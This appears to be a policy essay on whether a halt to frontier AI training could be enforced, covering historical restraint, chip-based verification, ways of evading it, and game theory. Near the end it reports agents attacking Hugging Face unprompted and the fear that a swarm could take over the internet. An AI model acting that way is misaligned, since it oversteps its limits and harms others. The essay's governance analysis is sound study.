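Restraint ought to be easier when a technology has little military or commercial value, when it needs facilities that others can see, when only a few suppliers control what it needs, and when the people involved share a fear of it. The table gives rough judgements of how well the six cases and frontier model training meet these conditions.

| Technology | Military or commercial value | Visible facilities | Few suppliers | Shared fear | How well restraint held |
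|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Small at the time | No | No, but few laboratories and public funding | Strong among the scientists | Well, for months |
| Cloning and germline editing | Small so far | No | No | Strong | Well, with one known breach |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | No | No | Strong | Badly in the Soviet Union, better elsewhere |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Very large | Mostly | Yes | Strong | Fairly well |
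| Gain-of-function research | Small | No | No, but the state was the main funder | Disputed | Well, within its scope |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | No | Few laboratories have the skills | Strong among the scientists | Too early to tell |
| Frontier AI training | Very large | Yes, for large training runs | Yes | Growing but disputed | No lasting attempt so far |

Most of the successes involved technologies that few people badly wanted. The exception is limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, which is also the case that frontier AI most resembles. Many governments had strong reasons to want the bomb, but uranium enrichment plants and reactors are hard to hide, and few countries could supply the equipment. The Soviet biological programme, by contrast, made weapons of doubtful use but was easier to hide, because a plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines.

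Frontier AI is somewhere between the two on visibility. A very large training run needs an industrial site, which inspectors can find. But the same computers have many other uses, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that it may be hard to tell dangerous work from harmless work. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that the task becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. Governments would then have to watch every computer that could run the model, rather than just those that could train it, and nobody can reliably confirm that all copies are gone.

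Frontier AI is easier to restrict for now because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips. Nuclear exporters were also few, and they used that position to set conditions on what they sold.

The leaders of the AI companies share much of the fear. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably when Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. Berg's group was in a stronger position, because the scientists who were afraid of the experiments were the ones who would have done them, and they could simply choose not to. An AI company that stops gives up revenue and has to explain itself to its investors. Governments are even more divided, since many officials fear falling behind China at least as much as they fear the technology.

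Maas mentions other conditions that have made restraint easier, which AI mostly doesn't meet. One is that the technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned no money during development. A half-built nuclear bomb is worthless, whereas each generation of AI models brings in customers who help to pay for the next. Another is that one institution controlled the whole project and could end it with a single decision, whereas OpenAI's board could at most have ended OpenAI's own work on AI.

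### Whether AI is too valuable to restrain

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think the history is irrelevant, because nobody has ever given up anything as valuable as advanced AI is expected to be. Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 letter, told a US Senate hearing that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion and called this "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, calculates that this is about 222 times the value of the American stock market, and complains that Russell gave no evidence for it. Investors do not need to believe a figure anywhere near that high to keep funding AI. Karpf reports that Anthropic boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public.

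Mechanize makes the sceptic's case well in the passages that Drago quotes. Nuclear power is easy to restrict because people can burn coal or gas instead. The real test is a technology that has no substitute and gives its owner a quick, overwhelming advantage, and Mechanize thinks efforts to prevent such technologies will always fail. It cites nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them.

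The Montreal Protocol of 1987 fits this argument. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, even though they were profitable and used in refrigerators and spray cans everywhere. But manufacturers could develop replacements, and owners of refrigerators hardly noticed the change. A company that wants AGI has no obvious replacement for it, although narrower AI systems could provide some of the benefits.

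Nuclear weapons are a weaker example than Mechanize suggests, because most of the countries that considered building them decided not to. A sceptic can reply that West Germany and Japan had American protection as a substitute. This is largely true, and it shows what an agreement on AI might have to offer countries that are behind, such as access to the benefits and some protection from whoever is ahead. Such offers do not help with the leaders. No treaty stopped the United States or the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons, and a halt to frontier training would have to restrain the companies and countries that are ahead.

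Drago complains that the sceptic's claim is unfalsifiable, since anyone can say afterwards that a technology people gave up must not have offered a decisive advantage. One can avoid this problem by looking at what people expected at the time. Kennedy expected the bomb's advantages to tempt many more countries than they did. Maas writes more generally in Verfassungsblog that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people often expected.

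The sceptic is therefore right that a lasting halt to frontier AI would be harder than anything in the table except perhaps nuclear non-proliferation, and that it would require something that was never attempted under non-proliferation. But the difficulty depends on how much the leaders want the technology and whether they trust each other, so the premise that possible things get built relies on the premise that rivals would not stop.

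### Whether talk of inevitability makes it true

If enough people believe that nobody can halt AI development, nobody will try, and it will continue partly because of that belief. Schneider's *Shells and peripherals* quotes the historian Leo Marx, who argued that treating technology as something that acts by itself "relieves the citizenry of onerous decision-making obligations". Dotson (2015) connects similar beliefs with "permissionless innovation", the view that companies should be free to try new technologies without asking first.

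This belief is also convenient for companies. According to Drago, Mechanize is competing for scarce researchers and needs them to think that full automation will happen with or without them. He adds that people who really believed their cause was inevitable would not bother to promote it. That goes too far, because someone can be sure a technology is coming and still want to be the one who gets rich from it.

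The best evidence about legislators comes from Leach, who analysed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms were public and anyone could send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of the experts' proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach concludes that the idea that AI development is inevitable directly shaped how senators saw their own role.

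Industry witnesses and senators talked in the same way at the hearings, but that does not show that the witnesses persuaded the senators, or that anyone would otherwise have voted for a pause. Booker used the image at the first hearing and Dally only at the third, so Booker did not get it from him. Blumenthal also gave his own reason, comparing AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Within weeks he and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of powerful models to have a licence, which is hard to reconcile with Leach's suggestion that Blumenthal would not consider limiting the companies' power.

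A better test would be an experiment that randomly assigned legislators or voters to read either that AI is unstoppable or about technologies that people had restrained. If the first group supported a halt less but thought AI just as dangerous, talk of inevitability would have had an effect. Internal government records would also help if they showed officials dropping a workable proposal because they assumed that nothing could be done. It would also be useful to know whether researchers who join AI companies would have refused if they had thought that refusing mattered.

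A false belief about what is possible can hold a technology back. Maas reports that investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Beliefs can also push a technology forward. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they expected Germany to build a bomb, although Germany had given up any serious attempt by 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to race against. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, so by then the project no longer depended on the belief that had started it.

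Such predictions can also lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. Kennedy warned of 15 or 20 nuclear powers to win support for a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban less than five months later.

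## Whether a halt could be enforced

The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. This example appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt. A halt to AI development would have the same problem, since governments can only enforce a ban on what they can detect. Inspectors can look for the chips used in the largest training runs, which take tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. Tugendhat's argument assumes that governments could not detect enough, which would be true if enforcement meant finding ideas.

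### Why enforcement starts with chips

An AI developer needs data, methods, skilled people and compute. Anyone can copy data and methods for almost nothing, and people can move abroad. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects made in a few factories, so a government can count them.

The supply chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company that makes all the world's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. The memory and processor must then be packaged together, and according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), no other company can match TSMC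 at this either. Nvidia designs the great majority of the finished chips.

A few companies buy most AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022.

Analysts count this compute in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the best available in 2023. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million, and together they needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips alone in the third quarter of 2026. Any register of chips would therefore need constant updating.

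The supply chain may not stay this narrow. China is building its own and already makes some notable AI chips. But new ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect production to spread much in the next few years.

Advocates of a halt focus on training because it needs far more chips than running a finished model. According to *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas a few are enough to run it.

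### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose governments want to stop training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of chips a developer needs for one is

n = C / (s × t)

where C is the compute for the whole run, s is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. If an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its rated speed, the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in 100 days with some 29,000 chips.

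Algorithmic progress reduces that number. If better methods divide the compute needed for the same capability by g every year, a developer who initially needs n chips will need only n / gʸ after y years. If g is 3, about 1,100 chips are enough after three years.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives its main result, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Most newer estimates are higher:

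- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about sixfold a year.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold in recent models and expects about 20-fold over the following year.

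A much lower figure, 2.2-fold, is Epoch AI's calculation from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

The table applies these rates to the run that needs 29,000 chips today. The last two columns show when the run would fit into a site of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, and into a cluster of 16 chips, the largest that MIRI would leave unmonitored.

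| Yearly improvement | Chips needed after three years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 2,600 | 16 months | 9 years |
| 3-fold | 1,100 | 12 months | 7 years |
| 6-fold | 130 | 7 months | 4 years |
| 10-fold | 29 | 6 months | 3 years |
| 20-fold | 4 | 4 months | 2½ years |

A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date quickly. After one year at Epoch AI's rate, a law that caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that take 10²⁷ FLOP today.

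These estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's post describes a criticism of one earlier estimate, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods. The critic argues that progress could be up to nine times slower than that estimate. All the estimates also cover a period when the largest training runs kept growing, and there are reasons to expect slower progress during a halt.

The highest figures measure catching up with someone else's larger model, which followers can do with little compute by distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. If the leaders stopped, followers would have no better models to distil.

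Some methods also help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gain to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. At very small scales, a decade of progress might have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, compared with 22,000 in the 2024 study. If that pattern holds, a halt on larger runs would also remove much of the benefit of better methods. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions about large models come from extrapolating by a factor of 100,000.

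Two other papers suggest that a cap on compute alone would not be enough. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some improvements help small models too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps would dramatically slow the search for better methods, and recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal ones.

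Nobody knows the rate under a halt, because there has never been a long one. It would probably be below 20-fold, but even threefold would be a serious problem for a halt meant to last several years.

### How a verified halt would work

Shavit, a researcher at Harvard, proposed the basic scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper named after a language model. It appeared in March 2023, the same month as the open letter. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs so that an inspector could later check whether the snapshots came from a permitted run. Governments would monitor chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. Consumer computers would be exempt, and developers would not have to reveal their data or models.

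The MIRI draft of November 2025 turns this idea into the text of an international agreement, led by the United States and China. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and anyone can do smaller ones.
2. Within 120 days, each country registers every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register lists the location and type of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Owners keep their chips but have to house them at declared sites.
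3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Factories that they cannot monitor stop making AI chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.
4. At declared sites, inspectors use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check that the chips are running existing models and not training new ones. If they cannot tell, the owner has to switch the chips off.
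5. A developer that wants approval for a medium-sized run hands over its code, data and compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors both have to approve the run in writing, and the agreement's technical body can pause it later.
6. A country that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. If the governing council agrees, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.
7. Violators may face sanctions or lose their chips. As a last resort, other countries may sabotage or attack the data centres.

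Much of this has precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of missile sites although neither trusted the other.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed ceilings on training compute, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. MIRI's is the lowest, and it would have ruled out even Kimi K2.5, which a limit at GPT-4's compute would have allowed. The drawback of such a low ceiling is that a run just above it needs only about 300 H100s for 100 days, and satellites would probably miss a cluster that small. But a company that cheated by a small margin would get a fairly weak model, so inspectors would have time to catch it before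 it built anything much more dangerous.

The council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would keep the inspectors out, although it would arouse suspicion and both countries would still have their own intelligence services.

The agreement would also do little to stop a country that left openly. A country with a million H100s at declared sites could expel the inspectors and, in principle, finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three days. Scher and colleagues considered having everyone scrap their chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they think monitoring and the threat of retaliation would be enough, and because people would lose the use of existing AI.

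### Whether inspectors could tell what the chips are doing

Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing AI models. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish a data centre that is running these models for customers from one that is secretly training a model.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a promising way to detect hidden training runs. Large training runs usually proceed in synchronised steps, which leave a regular rhythm in the site's power use. A meter outside the chips can pick up this rhythm even when the operator claims to be running a finished model and tries to disguise the training. The method caught most disguised runs within a day. With the best disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93% more compute. The method works only at sites that inspectors know about.

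*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, some on or near the chips and others that depend on people. Inspectors could tap a site's network, rerun part of a declared computation to see whether the results match, and take reports from whistleblowers. No single check has to be perfect, because a cheater would have to fool several unrelated checks at once.

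Checks built into the chips are the least mature. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand covert attacks by a capable state, and such chips would take longer to come into general use. They think engineers could retrofit older chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if everything else fails, a government can cut the power to a data centre. That would stop the training, but it would also stop all other use of the chips, so few governments would agree to it for long.

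### Hidden and smuggled chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known ones does. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings housing only about 15%. It had looked only for large sites, and a government with access to sales records could do much better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for, enough for more than 30 runs like the one in the example if somebody could bring them together.

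Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In one test, software found every data centre above that level and missed all four below it. Four is too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like any other commercial building, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a state tries to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

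Smuggled chips are harder to find because they leave few records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Even the lower figure is more than three times the 29,000 in the example. But smuggled chips may go to many separate buyers, so no one group necessarily has that many.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments could not ignore existing chips, even though new and better ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They would combine sales records, electricity data, inspections and interviews with technicians to find these chips, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Governments could also buy chips from small owners, or move the chips to a monitored site and let the owners use them remotely. *The Closing Window* recommends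 that new chips work only if they report their location, and that small customers rent computing power instead of buying chips.

These measures should work fairly well against companies, which need suppliers, customers and staff. A determined state would be harder to stop, because it can use military sites and silence its own officials. But everyone who built and ran the site would have to keep it secret, and they might be afraid of superintelligence too.

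### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually keep the chips for a training run close together because the chips constantly exchange data. Newer training methods need to exchange much less. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a developer could use these methods to exceed MIRI's training limit by spreading a run across many small sites, each below the size that owners have to register.

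This is a serious objection, and Rahman, who works at MIRI, treats it as a reason to change the rules. The paper recommends tracking chips, tracing payments, encouraging whistleblowers and registering clusters by memory as well as speed. MIRI's draft already counts memory for this purpose. Governments could also look for suspicious network traffic, though a competent opponent might disguise it.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes a company that spreads a training run over several of its own clusters from a community of volunteers who contribute computers. The company is easier to stop because it has an owner and a budget. A volunteer network may have no central point that a government could shut down, but its models have so far been small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions start-ups that had trained models with up to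 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, whereas the largest version of Meta's LLaMA had 65 billion in 2023.

The same paper describes a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governments would need total control over all such computing to govern it. This overstates the difficulty today, since frontier training still depends on specialised chips that most people do not own. But according to the paper, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Kryś and colleagues think export controls would remain useful, because even scattered training needs chips.

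### Progress without large training runs

Developers can improve a model a great deal after its main training run, for example by training it further on difficult problems or letting it reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single improvement of this kind often helps as much as using five to 30 times the training compute. MIRI's separate limit on further training would restrict some of these improvements, but no limit on training can stop people from running a model for longer. Very heavy use needs many chips, however, so inspectors might find it at the large sites they already monitor.

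The only way to stop the remaining progress is to restrict research. MIRI's draft would forbid research that makes general AI models more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on distributed training and better AI chips. Research on AI for medicine, self-driving cars and other specific uses would continue. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary because ordinary home computers would otherwise eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models.

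By one estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, only hundreds of whom may be critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, track their job changes, and place auditors in organisations whose work comes close to what is banned. A government would have trouble recruiting the best of them for a secret project without being noticed.

But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Inspectors might never notice a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers. Officials would also have to decide which papers are about medicine and which are about general intelligence, even though the same method may serve both. This part of the draft would give them considerable power over scientists. It also comes closest to Tugendhat's law against maths, and in the United States it would run into the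 free-speech problems that defeated the encryption rules.

All this assumes that people do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much by themselves to advance the creation of superintelligence. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. If AI systems can do most of the research too, interviewing researchers will not be enough. Inspectors would also have to check what people use existing models for, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

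Even if a developer deleted such a model, nobody could prove that no copy remained. The files of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a developer makes many copies during training. A halt is therefore much easier to enforce before anyone has trained a model that can replace AI researchers.

### Which halts could be enforced, and for how long

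The US government could halt the largest training runs of its own companies almost immediately if Congress gave it the power, because there are few such companies and their data centres are well known. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of a government order, although that order did not affect training. The government could maintain a halt indefinitely, but it could not stop development elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up with the American frontier in about six months. By December 2026 Moonshot's best open-weight model was only about three months behind on one measure, though Moonshot might slow down once it had nobody to follow.

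If the United States and China agreed to stop training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, they could start checking within weeks, using satellites, sales records and inspectors at known sites. They could switch off any chips whose use they could not verify. Without limits on research, these checks would be dependable for between four and 16 months, after which a forbidden run might fit into a site that satellites miss. *The Closing Window* similarly concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. If both governments wanted a six-month pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter, they could therefore enforce it today, at least for the largest runs. In 2023, Manheim had good reason to think this impossible.

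A halt of several years would take much more preparation. Countries might complete the registers in four months, but moving chips to monitored sites could take longer, and secure monitoring on the chips themselves is probably years away. Until then, inspectors could do the monitoring if governments let them in. If training methods kept becoming three to ten times more efficient each year, the run that needs 29,000 chips today would fit into a cluster too small to register after about three to seven years. Research restrictions could extend that period, perhaps greatly, but nobody has tried to enforce them on a field this large. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, which would depend more on those restrictions than on counting chips.

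Countries other than the United States and China would also have to take part in a halt. Scher and colleagues expect that if only those two stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

A ban on superintelligence that sets no limit on compute or research, like the one in the 2025 statement, could not be enforced as written, because inspectors would not know what to look for. A ban on all AI research would be even harder to enforce, since anyone with a laptop could break it.

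Governments can do some of the preparation for a halt without committing to one. They could start registering large clusters, require new chips to report their location, pay for research on monitoring, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries that would refuse inspections. *The Closing Window* argues for starting early because some losses are almost impossible to reverse. For example, once developers learn a cheaper way to train a model, a government cannot make them forget it, whereas it can repair a faulty monitoring system.

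## Whether rivals would stop too

Competition is probably the most common reason for rejecting a halt. Opponents say that if one country or company stops, another will continue, and the technology will arrive anyway in worse hands. Tugendhat named Russia and China as competitors, but China matters far more, because the few companies that Clifford thought could afford the next models were all in the United States, London or China.

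The argument that rivals would not stop is much weaker for companies than for countries. A government can stop every company under its jurisdiction at once, and most of the leading developers are American. No authority can compel both the United States and China to stop, so they would need an agreement that each believed the other would keep.

American technology executives have pressed the argument on their government for years. In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts this and points out that the people making the argument benefit from it. Their interest is a reason to check the argument, though it could still be right. In a paper on two scenarios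 for 2028, Anthropic argues more carefully that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules, and that they are ahead now largely because they have more compute.

### When it pays to continue

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when the argument works. Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to halt frontier training or continue. In the table below, higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

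| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B halts, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by halting. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by halting. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

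The table leaves out the danger that somebody loses control of a very powerful AI system. Suppose both governments come to believe that this danger lowers each country's result by 2 points on average unless both halt, because a catastrophe would harm both countries.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A should still continue if B does, since 0 is better than −1. But if B halts, A now gets 3 by halting and only 2 by continuing. Each country wants to halt if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

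More generally, let d be the average loss that each country expects if anyone continues. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once d is greater than 1. If a catastrophe would cost 20 points, five times the best prize in the first table, a government needs to think its probability is only a little above 5%. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will halt. A does better by halting when

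q > 1/d

If d is 2, A must think B is more likely than not to halt, but if d is 5, a 20% chance is enough. A government that fears AI more therefore needs less confidence that its rival will halt.

Both governments have to believe in the danger. If only A's does, B's government still judges its options by the first table and continues, and A then does better to continue too. The exception is if two countries in a hurry are more dangerous than one, as they may be. If the second country adds more than 1 point to the expected loss, A should halt even if B never does. Yudkowsky's position is close to this, because he expects everyone to die whoever builds superintelligence first.

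Promises alone don't solve a stag hunt. A government that plans to continue still gains if the other one halts (2 points instead of 0), so it would promise to halt whether or not it meant to. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990. For its promise to be believed, a government has to let its rival check that it has halted.

The numbers are invented, and much of the dispute is about what they should be. The 4 in the first table is based on the assumption that being ahead in AI gives a country a large and lasting advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when energy, factories and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks why the United States would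 still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This is a good question, because assuming that AI will be that powerful increases the danger of losing control of it as well as the value of being ahead.

### More competitors and better information

The tables treat continuing as a single choice, but a developer that continues can be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this with several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

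A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of n teams chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

If every team knows everyone's skill, the leader chooses

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead over the team in second place. Safety cannot go above 1 in either case. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

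| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% |

More teams make a disaster more likely because the leader usually has a smaller lead and can take fewer precautions without falling behind. Information about rivals also makes it more likely, because a leader that sees one close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Halving the enmity between the two teams, meaning how much each minds losing to the other, lowers the 67% to 42% and the 50% to zero.

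Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Most teams then take full precautions and only the least skilled take risks, so adding teams makes it less likely that one of the least skilled wins.

Frontier AI looks more like the case where every team knows the others' skill. Developers publish test scores with each release, and independent groups calculate how many days the leading Chinese models are behind. The model's result does not count against verification itself, because the teams in the model have no way to agree to stop, and inspectors would mainly check whether the others had stopped. But inspectors would learn even more than developers and independent groups publish, so the result suggests that they should not tell each side exactly how advanced the other is. If the agreement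 collapsed, that information would give both sides a better view of a close race.

The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can learn from each other's accidents. The model is better evidence about the direction of these effects than about their size.

### Unilateral and agreed halts

Pause advocates mostly accept that a country could lose by stopping alone. The 2023 letter called for a pause that included "all key actors", PauseAI wants a treaty among all UN members, and MIRI's draft agreement starts with the United States and China. These proposals are for countries to stop together (the top left cell of the table), whereas Tugendhat's point about rivals is an objection to one country stopping alone (the top right cell). He gave no reason why the leading countries could not stop together.

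His point does apply to a unilateral halt, though how much ground the halting side loses depends on how long the halt lasts. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026. American companies would probably still be ahead after a pause of a few weeks, just as OpenAI was still near the front after its 11-day pause. They would probably lose their lead in a year-long pause, although Chinese developers might slow down if they had nobody to follow.

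Opponents reasonably reply that nobody has signed an agreement yet. The two governments would have to agree on what to stop, both would have to be frightened enough to want to stop it, and each would have to trust the other for as long as the halt lasted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Until there is an agreement that both sides trust, each government has to assume that the other will continue, which makes continuing the better choice in both tables.

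Inspections make an agreement easier to trust because they limit how long a country can benefit from cheating. Suppose the two countries face the first table again every few months, and both go back to racing for good once either catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gains 1 point before the inspectors notice and loses 1 point in every later round. It has no reason to cheat if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. A halt could therefore hold even between governments that don't fear AI.

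This fails if a country can win permanently in a single round. People who expect recursive self-improvement fear that a few months of secret work might produce a lead that nobody could close. An agreed halt should therefore be easier to maintain if it starts well before AI can recursively improve itself.

### How Amodei's position changed in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the danger seriously but still rejects a halt. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". One of his reasons, similar to Tugendhat's comparison with mathematics, was that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and compute.

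His other reason was competition. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He thought AI was too valuable to them, and he saw no meaningful way to enforce a deal. But he thought democracies could deny these countries chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

On 12 September Amodei called for the frontier companies to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

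He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access that employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
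2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

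A company can take only the first step on its own. That step also makes the others more practical, because evaluators who can see what happens inside a company can tell its rivals whether it has slowed down.

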